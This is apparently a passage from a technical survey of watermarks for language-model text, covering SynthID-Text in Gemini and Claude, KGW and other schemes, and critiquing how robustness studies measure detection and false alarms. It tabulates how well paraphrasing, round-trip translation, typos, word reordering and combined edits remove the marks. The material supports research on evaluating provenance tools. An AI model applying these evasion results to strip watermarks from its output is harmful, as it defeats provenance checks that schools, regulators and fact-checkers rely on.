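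The public still can't check a text for Claude's watermark. Anthropic offers the detector as a private preview to eligible organisations, including regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, schools and independent researchers, and to some businesses that must check their own output. Anthropic's public checking tool covers only signed labels attached to files. Restricting access to the detector makes it harder for an attacker to test one version of a text after another, but it also prevents a student accused of using Claude from running the test alone.

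### Tests of the open version

Google has published the code for SynthID-Text, so researchers can add the watermark to open models and attack it there. Liang and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. At a false positive rate of 1%, their detector caught 99.8% of the unedited texts. The results after small edits depended heavily on the kind of edit:

| Change | Texts still detected |
|---|---|
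| Using contractions | 93.5% |
| Misspelling words | 92.8% |
| Swapping in synonyms | 91.9% |
| Changing the order of words | 41.5% |
| Adding typos | 32.1% |

Anthropic's statement about light editing fits the first three rows. In the last two, the text remained readable but lost most of its mark, probably because the edits were more numerous or disturbed more contexts. DIPPER lowered detection to 65.4% at a mild setting and 49.8% at a stronger one. The watermark held up a little better at that stronger setting than in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, whose stronger use of DIPPER hid 62% to 68% of SynthID-Text passages. Translation into French and back left 23.2% detectable.

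Schäfer and colleagues compared SynthID-Text with other watermarks under paraphrasing and translation by GPT-4o-mini. The false positive rates are again only nominal after rewriting.

| Change | Detected at 1% FPR | Detected at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | |
| Paraphrasing | 42.3% | 60.7% |
| Translation into German | 2.3% | 6.1% |
| Translation into French | 2.5% | 6.9% |

SynthID-Text survived paraphrasing about twice as often as KGW did in the same experiment, but translation removed the watermark almost completely. The detection rates in the last two rows are barely above the rates at which the detector would flag unmarked English text.

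Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who present a competing watermark in *BiMark*, found that watermarks were easier to detect in longer paraphrased texts. They paraphrased text from Llama-3-8B with DIPPER at a mild setting that slightly changed the wording and order. The detector caught 50% of SynthID-Text passages at 50 tokens, 76% at 100, 95% at 200 and 97% at 300. For KGW, the rate rose from 13% to 67% over the same range. If the scores follow a bell curve and the false positive rate was 1%, as in the study's main experiment, the square-root rule predicts 83% for SynthID-Text at 100 tokens and 99% at 200, so detection recovered almost as fast as predicted.

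These figures are probably better than a deployed system would achieve. Feng and colleagues appear to have used a context of two tokens for all the watermarks, while the *Nature* experiments used four. If a paraphraser changed 20% of the tokens at random, detection would need about 2.4 times as much text with a context of four tokens as with two. The model was also continuing news articles at a high sampling temperature, which makes more next tokens plausible and so allows a stronger watermark.

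### Why the Vaporizer figures look low

SynthID-Text seems much harder to remove in *Vaporizer* (May 2026), at least partly because the study used a strict test of success. Ng, Ngo and Chattopadhyay applied nine attacks to marked answers to 100 writing prompts, and the best one succeeded only 14% of the time. They counted an attack as successful only if the g-score fell below 0.5, but even their unmarked texts averaged 0.501, with a standard deviation of 0.009. Their marked texts averaged 0.563.

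Even an attack that removed the watermark completely would usually fail this test because, according to the bell curve, only about 46% of unmarked texts would score below 0.5. A provider that used 0.5 as its threshold would therefore wrongly flag roughly half of all human-written texts.

The published averages and standard deviations allow a fairer estimate. A false positive rate of 1% requires a threshold of about 0.522, which is 2.33 standard deviations above the unmarked average. The last column gives the estimated number of attacked texts that would score below this threshold.

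| Attack | Average g-score | Success as reported | Estimated evasion at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym swaps | 0.510 | 11% | 91% |
| Simple paraphrasing | 0.512 | 5% | 89% |
| Changing the order of words | 0.512 | 9% | 87% |
| Deleting words | 0.514 | 3% | 81% |
| German and back | 0.526 | 2% | 38% |
| French and back | 0.527 | 3% | 38% |
| Spanish and back | 0.530 | 2% | 31% |
| Paraphrasing model A | 0.538 | 14% | 34% |
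| Paraphrasing model B | 0.544 | 3% | 17% |

These estimates change the study's ranking as well as its numbers. The 14% belongs to a paraphrasing model that left more than half of the watermark's average signal in place. It did best because its scores varied widely, from 0.425 to 0.650, so more of them happened to fall below 0.5. Its highest score is above that of any original marked text. The scores may vary this much because the model returned much shorter texts, whose averages are noisier. If so, the threshold of 0.522 is also too low for them, and the 34% is unreliable.

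Synonym swaps reduced the average signal from 0.062 above the unmarked level to 0.009, about 15% of the original. This is close to the 17% given by the formula for random replacement when an editor replaces 30% of the tokens at h = 4, and Ng and colleagues allowed up to 30% substitution. But the swaps also raised the average number of grammar errors per text from 2 to 24, and simple paraphrasing raised it just as much. The round-trip translations removed less of the mark, but they are more realistic attacks because they kept the errors near the original level and the meaning closer to the source.

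The threshold can also make the watermark look weaker than it is. Tamim and Khan tested the version of SynthID-Text in MarkLLM, an open collection of watermarking software, on text from Google's Gemma-2-9b-it. Their detector labelled a text as watermarked only if its weighted score exceeded 0.53, and as uncertain if the score was between 0.47 and 0.53. It recognised six of 30 unedited watermarked texts and labelled the other 24 uncertain. For a 200-token text with 30 equally weighted rounds, a score of 0.53 would correspond to z = 4.6, so some of those 24 texts may have contained strong evidence of a watermark and still been labelled uncertain.

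A lower threshold might not have solved the problem, because the scores seem to have been noisy. The detector also flagged 10 of 184 paraphrased human texts (5.4%), and paraphrasing raised the score of a marked text in nearly a fifth of cases. The detector missed 58 of the 59 paraphrases (98%) of texts it had originally caught, but these came from only six originals. The experiment is better evidence that the setup needed calibration than that paraphrasing generally removes 98% of SynthID-Text marks.

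### Whether anyone has tested a deployed watermark

None of these experiments used the watermark in Gemini or Claude. The open code shows how SynthID-Text works, but a provider chooses its own context width, number of rounds, scoring method and threshold. A better detector could recover more of the mark than the plain average does. The mark could also be weaker, for example if the model is more certain of each next word or the provider uses methods that speed up generation. Dathathri and colleagues describe one such method that preserves the speed gain but may make the watermark harder to detect.

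Outsiders have lacked the access needed to measure how well the deployed watermarks withstand editing. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) reports testing the open version of SynthID-Text because Gemini returned only a yes-or-no result, without a score. Such a result is enough to count how many texts an edit hides from the detector, but it doesn't show how close the remaining texts came to the threshold.

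Researchers have run one independent test on a provider's live system, but it looked for a watermark and didn't measure robustness. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) presents a statistical test that looks for a watermark's influence on a model's answers without the key. The test detected SynthID-Text on an open Gemma model but found no sign of it in the programming interface for Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is consistent with Google's statement that it had deployed the watermark only on its website and in its app.

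No published independent study seems to have measured how well either company's deployed watermark survives paraphrasing or translation. That could change, since outside researchers can apply for access to Anthropic's private preview. Until they publish results, the companies' own statements are the only direct evidence about their settings, and neither company has published detection rates for edited text from its chatbot.

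### What a removable watermark is worth

Critics argue that a watermark is of little use if anyone can remove it. Ng and colleagues conclude that removal takes only reasonable effort, and report attacking a SynthID-Text sample in about six minutes on a consumer graphics card. Tamim and Khan go further and argue that the watermarks they tested don't meet the standards of a court. They imagine a trial in which the prosecution presents a detected watermark, and the defence paraphrases the text until the detector no longer finds the watermark.

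That example is less damaging than it sounds, because the paraphrase is a new text and its low score doesn't explain why the original scored high. To judge the original, a court needs to know how often unmarked text reaches such a score by chance. The false positives in Tamim and Khan's experiment are therefore a more serious objection to using a watermark as evidence than the ease of removing it. Ease of removal matters when someone treats a negative result as proof that a person wrote the text, a conclusion Anthropic explicitly warns against.

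A positive result can also mislead, even when the watermark is real, because it can't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited a person's writing. *Provenance, Not Proof*, a commentary from the United Nations University, argues that Anthropic's policy is narrower than suggested by news coverage that presented it as a milestone in transparency.

The companies defend the watermark on more modest grounds. Dathathri and colleagues say it complements other methods and helps against both accidental and deliberate misuse. Anthropic says that watermarks can give people useful context about a text's origin, and that it is arguable whether a completely rewritten text is still AI-generated. In the *Nature* paper, 30 rounds of the tournament slowed a 7-billion-parameter model by only 0.57%, and users didn't notice a difference in quality.

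On this view, the watermark is mainly for text that nobody tries to disguise. Suppose a website receives 1,000 long machine-written posts, 800 of them pasted unchanged from a chatbot. If the detector catches 95% of the unchanged posts and none of the others, it still identifies 760. No one knows the true share of unchanged text, which will vary by setting.

Missed texts matter more to some users of a detector than to others. A company that wants to keep machine-written pages out of its training data benefits from every page the detector recognises, and loses little when it misses a paraphrased one. A review site most wants to stop organisers of fake reviews, but they have a reason to rewrite every text, so the detector will mostly miss them. In a school, the detector would catch a student who pasted an answer unchanged but miss one who had it paraphrased first.

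## Why studies of robustness report such different numbers

After paraphrasing, the KGW watermark looks fairly robust in some studies and useless in others. Kirchenbauer and colleagues reported an AUC above 0.9 for paraphrased texts of 600 tokens. In a 2024 comparison of attacks, Liu and colleagues (a different team from the designers of SIR) detected the watermark in only 3.5% of paraphrased texts. Both groups used a γ of 0.25 and a bias of 2, but their results can both be right because AUC and detection rate measure different things.

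### From an AUC to a detection rate

Suppose the scores of marked and unmarked texts follow bell curves with the same spread, and the average marked text scores d standard deviations above the average unmarked one. The difference between two randomly chosen scores then has a standard deviation of √2, so the marked text scores higher with probability

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x. The detection rate also depends on the threshold t:

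TPR = Φ(d − t)

If detector scores for watermarked and unwatermarked text are normally distributed with equal variance, an AUC of 0.90 means that the two averages are 1.81 standard deviations apart. For a false positive rate of 1%, the threshold must be 2.33 standard deviations above the unwatermarked average, and the detector then catches about 30% of watermarked text. For a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the threshold must be 4.26 standard deviations above that average, and the same detector catches 0.7%.

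| AUC | TPR at 10% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 46% | 13% | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 70% | 30% | 0.7% |
| 0.95 | 85% | 50% | 3% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 83% | 16% |

A detection rate of 3.5% would fit an AUC of 0.90 if the detector wrongly flagged about one unmarked text in 7,000. But Liu and colleagues report only a threshold of 0.95 for all their watermarks, not a false positive rate. If that threshold means a false positive rate of 5%, an AUC of 0.90 would correspond to a detection rate of 57%, and 3.5% would be no better than chance. The gap could come from a strict threshold or from a paraphraser that removed the whole watermark.

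Guo and colleagues report only AUCs in their comparison of paraphrasing and translation. Their KGW texts had an AUC of 0.95 before any attack, so by this formula a detector with a 1% false positive rate would have caught half of them. After paraphrasing, the AUC was 0.80, which corresponds to catching 13% at the same false positive rate.

The formula can also underestimate detection. If a paraphraser copies one text in five unchanged and erases the watermark from the rest, the AUC is only 0.60, but the detector still catches about 20% of the texts at a very strict threshold. If the scores followed two bell curves of equal width with the same AUC, almost none of the texts would score above that threshold.

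### False alarms and denominators

Papers often report a nominal false positive rate, which is calculated from theory. Luan and colleagues tested several detectors on a million unmarked web texts. At a nominal rate of 1 in 100,000, a detector should flag ten of them. KGW with h = 1 flagged exactly ten, but the self-hash version flagged 136. RDF, a secret-sequence watermark, flagged only 0.25% of unmarked texts at a nominal rate of 1%. Comparing detectors at the same nominal rate can therefore favour one scheme over another.

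Success rates also depend on which texts the researchers count. Tamim and Khan obtained 304 valid paraphrases of KGW texts, but the detector had already missed the watermark in 204 of the originals. Paraphrasing removed the watermark from all of the other 100, so the removal rate is 100% of the detected texts or 32.9% of all texts. For Unigram, the figures are 100% and 13.4%. Unigram's second figure is lower because the detector had missed a larger share of its original texts, not because its watermark resisted paraphrasing better.

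They also discarded paraphrases that were too different from the original, too similar to it, or more than twice or less than half its length. They reported that 23% to 34% passed, depending on the watermark. An attacker who can't apply such a filter would get a usable result less often than the removal rates suggest.

### Length, strength and source model

If d is 1.81 at 600 tokens, the square-root rule gives 1.05 at 200 tokens and 2.56 at 1,200. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector would catch 10% of the 200-token texts, 30% of the 600-token texts and 59% of the 1,200-token texts, even though the paraphraser damaged each token's watermark equally. A paraphraser that shortened the 600-token texts to 300 tokens would lower the detection rate from 30% to 15% just by reducing their length.

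In *Mark My Words*, Piet and colleagues mainly measured the length of text needed for detection. They had Llama 2 7B-chat write 296 book reports, short stories and fake news articles. For each text, they looked for the shortest opening passage that the detector flagged at a false positive rate of 2%, then took the median length, which was about 60 tokens for KGW.

That figure is for unedited text, and half of the texts needed more. A threshold of z = 4 would require nearly four times as much text, or about 230 tokens. The watermark was also much stronger than in most other studies. After testing more than 1,200 combinations of watermarks and settings, Piet and colleagues chose a KGW bias of 5 for all but the highest sampling temperature. A bias of 5 multiplies the odds of a green token by 148, compared with 7.4 for the usual bias of 2. Two studies can therefore both report results for "KGW"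 while testing watermarks of very different strengths.

Reported robustness also depends on the source model. Liang and colleagues built WaterPark, a platform for testing ten watermarks against twelve attacks. The table shows true positive rates at a 1% false positive rate after DIPPER paraphrased the text at a moderate setting.

| Watermark | OPT-1.3B | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 85.8% | 33.4% | 48.5% |
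| Unigram | 91.6% | 63.3% | 87.7% |
| Aaronson's scheme | 84.7% | 62.3% | 56.0% |
| RDF | 96.2% | 30.3% | 73.8% |
| SIR | 81.4% | 8.1% | 30.0% |

Liang and colleagues suggest that watermarks are weaker on Llama 3 than on OPT because Llama 3 tends to give its most likely next word a higher probability, which leaves the watermark less influence over the choice of word. Even before any attack, SIR scored 95.4% on OPT but 56.6% on Llama. Qwen was also given a different task, writing conclusions for research papers while the other two models continued web pages.

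One study concludes that the ranking of watermarks stays consistent across models, but its own figures don't support this. RDF ranked first on OPT but fourth on Llama. After translation into French and back, the detector caught 15.4% of RDF texts from OPT, 1.0% from Llama and 97.8% from Qwen. A study that tested only one of these models would have reached a conclusion about RDF that depended heavily on which model it used.

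### The attack and the unmarked texts

For each watermark, Liang and colleagues also had ChatGPT paraphrase 100 texts that the detectors had caught. A single rewrite brought every watermark's detection rate below 30%, whereas Unigram's lowest rate in the DIPPER table is 63.3%. They treat strong rewriters as mostly outside their scope because an attacker who has one could use it to write the text.

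*AliMark* (2026), which tests sentence-level watermarks, separates paraphrasers that reword one sentence at a time from models that can restructure a whole text. A test that uses only sentence-by-sentence paraphrasers leaves out merging and splitting sentences, the changes that would harm these watermarks most.

Piet and colleagues include translation in their main robustness score but leave out paraphrasing because, they say, it requires large models that may add their own watermarks. They plot each attack by how much quality it preserves and how many texts stay detectable, then draw a boundary through the most successful attacks. The score is twice the area under that boundary, so it runs from 0 to 1. GPT-3.5 paraphrasing could remove even watermarks with a perfect score of 1 in almost 70% of cases.

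Testing attacks one at a time can also make a watermark seem more robust than it is. Liu and colleagues tested eight watermarks against twelve attacks, in the 87 combinations where the attack applied to the watermark, and then applied attacks in pairs. Most pairs without paraphrasing or translation left 40% to 70% of KGW texts detectable, but synonym swaps followed by random word changes left 23.7%. Pairs that included paraphrasing or translation left almost none. Paraphrasing or translating second could even improve the text's quality by correcting errors from the first attack.

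In WaterPark, combining typos with swapped words lowered KGW's detection rate by 65 percentage points more than a single attack did. The extra drop was 83 points for Aaronson's scheme but only 8 for Unigram. Typos break words into different tokens and swaps change which tokens are next to each other, so together they disrupt many more contexts.

The choice of unmarked text can also shift the result. *DualGuard* (2025) compares paraphrased watermarked text with unparaphrased human writing. But paraphrasers use some words unusually often, and some of these may be green by chance. If this raised the score of all a paraphraser's output by half a standard deviation, text whose watermark had been completely erased would still have an AUC of 0.64 against ordinary human text, and a detector set to a 1% false positive rate would flag 3.4% of it. If the overused words were mostly red, a surviving watermark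 would look weaker than it is. A control group of unmarked texts paraphrased by the same model, like the one te Lintelo and colleagues used, reveals such a shift.

### Counting edits

An editing rate of 30% can mean 30% of all tokens, of all words or, as in the test by Luan and colleagues, of only the nouns, verbs and other eligible words. A rate based on eligible words may change only half as much of the text as the same rate based on all tokens.

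Edit distance can also misrepresent how much an edit weakens a watermark. Moving a 50-word paragraph from the beginning of an essay to the end counts as 50 deletions and 50 insertions, but it leaves almost every KGW score unchanged because the words keep their neighbours. Replacing 50 scattered words counts as only 50 edits but damages the watermark far more.

Some studies also mislabel their units. Guo and colleagues measured the distance between unmarked texts and their watermarked counterparts and reported the results, including 823 for KGW and 127 for SIR, as word-level edits. But the unmarked texts averaged 1,403 characters, or about 260 words, so the distance must count characters. It also doesn't measure damage, because two unmarked answers to the same prompt may differ just as much.

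### How meaning and quality are scored

Embedding similarity is a common test of whether a rewrite kept the meaning. One version, P-SP, averages the embeddings of all the word pieces in each text and compares the averages. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" contain the same pieces, so they get a perfect similarity score. BERTScore pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text and takes context into account, so the reversal should lower its score. But in a 300-token report, a single wrong date would barely change the score.

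Thresholds for these scores aren't comparable between studies. Tamim and Khan required a similarity of at least 0.75, but another embedding model might score the same pair of texts higher or lower. Te Lintelo and colleagues rescaled BERTScore so that unrelated texts score 0, which makes their 0.63 for paraphrases look low beside unscaled figures.

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is, not how good it is. Piet and colleagues rejected it because it favours repetitive text. Measurements by Luan and colleagues also show that two watermarks with similar perplexities can affect a model's performance very differently. Text with the RDF and UPV watermarks had perplexities of 23.7 and 25.5, compared with 5.1 for unmarked text. Yet the model solved 79% of school maths problems with the UPV watermark, close to its usual 81%, and only 2% with RDF. The perplexity test used the base version of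 the model and the maths test used the version trained to follow instructions, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Many studies now use a language model to grade the text. These judges tend to give higher grades to long answers and to their own writing. Piet and colleagues tried to limit these biases by using different models to write and to grade, and by listing the criteria in the instructions. With the same instructions, grades from Llama 2 agreed closely with those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although the judge in the benchmark was Llama 3. Agreement between models doesn't show that their grades account for missing facts. Some judges, like the main one that Diaa and colleagues used, aren't given the original text.

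MAUVE, another common measure, compares a collection of marked texts with a collection of unmarked ones. It can reveal a general change in style but can't identify individual texts that were ruined. It works best with more than 5,000 texts, so Piet and colleagues, who had 296, used it only as a secondary check.

Simple counts sometimes show differences that these scores miss. Guo and colleagues found that a classifier rated 68% of SIR texts as negative in tone, compared with 47% of unmarked texts. They also report a correlation of 0.91 between average sentence length and successful detection. The correlation seems to be based on averages for only four watermarks, so even one this high could easily arise by chance.

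Combining text quality and detection in one score can make a watermark look more robust against a more useful attack. Liu and colleagues define robustness as the average of the attacked text's quality score and the share of texts still detected. If an attack removes every watermark and leaves quality at 0.9, the watermark's robustness is 0.45. If another attack removes every watermark but lowers quality to 0.5, robustness is only 0.25. KGW's robustness averaged 0.51 against attacks on finished text, with quality at around 0.8, which implies that the detector caught only about 22% of the attacked texts.

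### Which watermarks resist which attacks

Liu and colleagues rank KGW above Unigram, with overall robustness scores of 0.52 and 0.44. In WaterPark, Unigram withstood DIPPER better than KGW on all three models. Liu and colleagues use a mixed score and don't define their threshold, so it is hard to say how much of this disagreement is real. But in theory and in most other tests, a fixed list such as Unigram's holds up better against edits made without knowledge of the list. The secret-sequence watermark from *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* has a similar advantage when words are replaced, because each replacement affects only one score.

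The table compares the main kinds of attack, using evidence from this and earlier sections. No scheme resists all of them. The table ranks the schemes only against each other, and a thorough rewrite by a current model may defeat all those listed as resistant to paraphrasing.

| Attack | What it destroys | Resists best | Loses most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing, inserting or deleting words | Scores of the edited token and the next h tokens | Fixed lists; secret sequences in some tests | Schemes with wide contexts |
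| Changing characters | The original tokens, because words split differently | Fixed lists; most schemes if the detector can restore the spelling | DIP and Unbias |
| Requesting emoji and deleting them | The context of almost every word | Fixed lists; SIR | Schemes that hash the preceding tokens |
| Mixing in human text | Very little, but it dilutes the signal | Aaronson's scheme; most schemes if the detector searches for marked passages | UPV and Unbias |
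| Paraphrasing | Most word sequences and many word choices | Fixed lists and some semantic schemes, against weaker paraphrasers | Schemes with wide contexts |
| Translating into another language | Nearly all tokens | Semantic schemes that group words across languages | Schemes that depend on exact tokens |
| Avoiding tokens learned from samples | The surplus of favoured tokens | Schemes with wide contexts, though ordinary paraphrasing often removes these | Fixed lists |
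| Renaming and restructuring code | Names and the contexts around them | Structural watermarks, against renaming | Schemes that hash the preceding tokens |

### What a comparable report should state

Liang and colleagues recommend testing several models, tasks and attack strengths, and reporting the TPR at a fixed false positive rate alongside the full curve. The disagreements above suggest a fuller list:

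- The source model, the task, the sampling temperature and the watermark's settings. Guo and colleagues name OPT-1.3B in their methods but OPT-13B in their limitations, so readers can't be sure which model they tested.
- The length of the texts in tokens, before and after the attack.
- The detection rate before and after the attack, as a share of all marked texts, at a false positive rate measured on real unmarked text.
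- The number of unmarked texts and their source, with results for unmarked texts that went through the same attack.
- The exact paraphraser or translator, the number of rounds, and the share of rewrites that the researchers discarded.
- A comparison of the facts in the rewritten text with those in the original, preferably by human readers.

Sample size limits how low a false positive rate a study can reliably measure. With 500 unmarked texts, the threshold for a 1% false positive rate depends on the five highest scores. To check a rate of 1 in 100,000, researchers need hundreds of thousands of texts, so the million used by Luan and colleagues was useful. Small numbers of marked texts cause similar uncertainty. Tamim and Khan's detector missed 21 of 30 unedited KGW texts, or 70%, but the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 83%.

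Results also vary with the key, since one key may put more common words on the green list than another. *AutoMark* (2026) repeats its tests with five keys and reports the worst result. It uses 1,000 replies of 200 to 300 tokens from Llama-3.1-8B and measures the TPR at a false positive rate of 1%, before and after word deletion, synonym substitution, back-translation and paraphrasing. The worst of five keys is a sensible figure for a provider that will deploy only one. But the lowest of five results is typically about 1.2 standard deviations below the average, so a scheme whose results vary more scores lower than another with the same average. Comparisons between studies therefore need the average as well.
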